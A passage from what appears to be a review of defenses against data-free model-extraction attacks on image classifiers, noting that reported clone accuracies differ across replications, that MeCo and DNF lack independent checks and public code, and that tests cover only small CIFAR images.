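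Independent tests of other defenses also disagree. Against P-poison on CIFAR-10, DFME's clone reached 78.06% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 70.53% in Yang and colleagues', although the two papers' clones of undefended models were less than a point apart. Guo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of EDM and also found much less protection than originally reported. MeCo's and DNF's results could change by as much when another group repeats them.

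The data-free results for MeCo and DNF still lack an independent check. Yang and colleagues tested EDM, InI and the nasty teacher against DFME, but not MeCo or DNF. Cheng and colleagues report results for MeCo combined with EDM against Knockoff Nets, but they may have taken these from earlier work, as they apparently did for EDM alone. An independent group would have to rebuild much of the experiment, because neither the DNF paper nor the main text of the MeCo paper links to public code.

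The tests also cover a narrow range of images. The DFMS-HL results for both defenses come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Luan and colleagues also ran DFME on ImageNet-100, but the best clone of the undefended victim reached only 35.89% accuracy after 200 million queries, so low clone accuracy on that dataset is largely due to the weak attack. Nguyen and colleagues left out ImageNet for lack of time, so their results don't show whether newer hard-label attacks do better on larger and more varied images.
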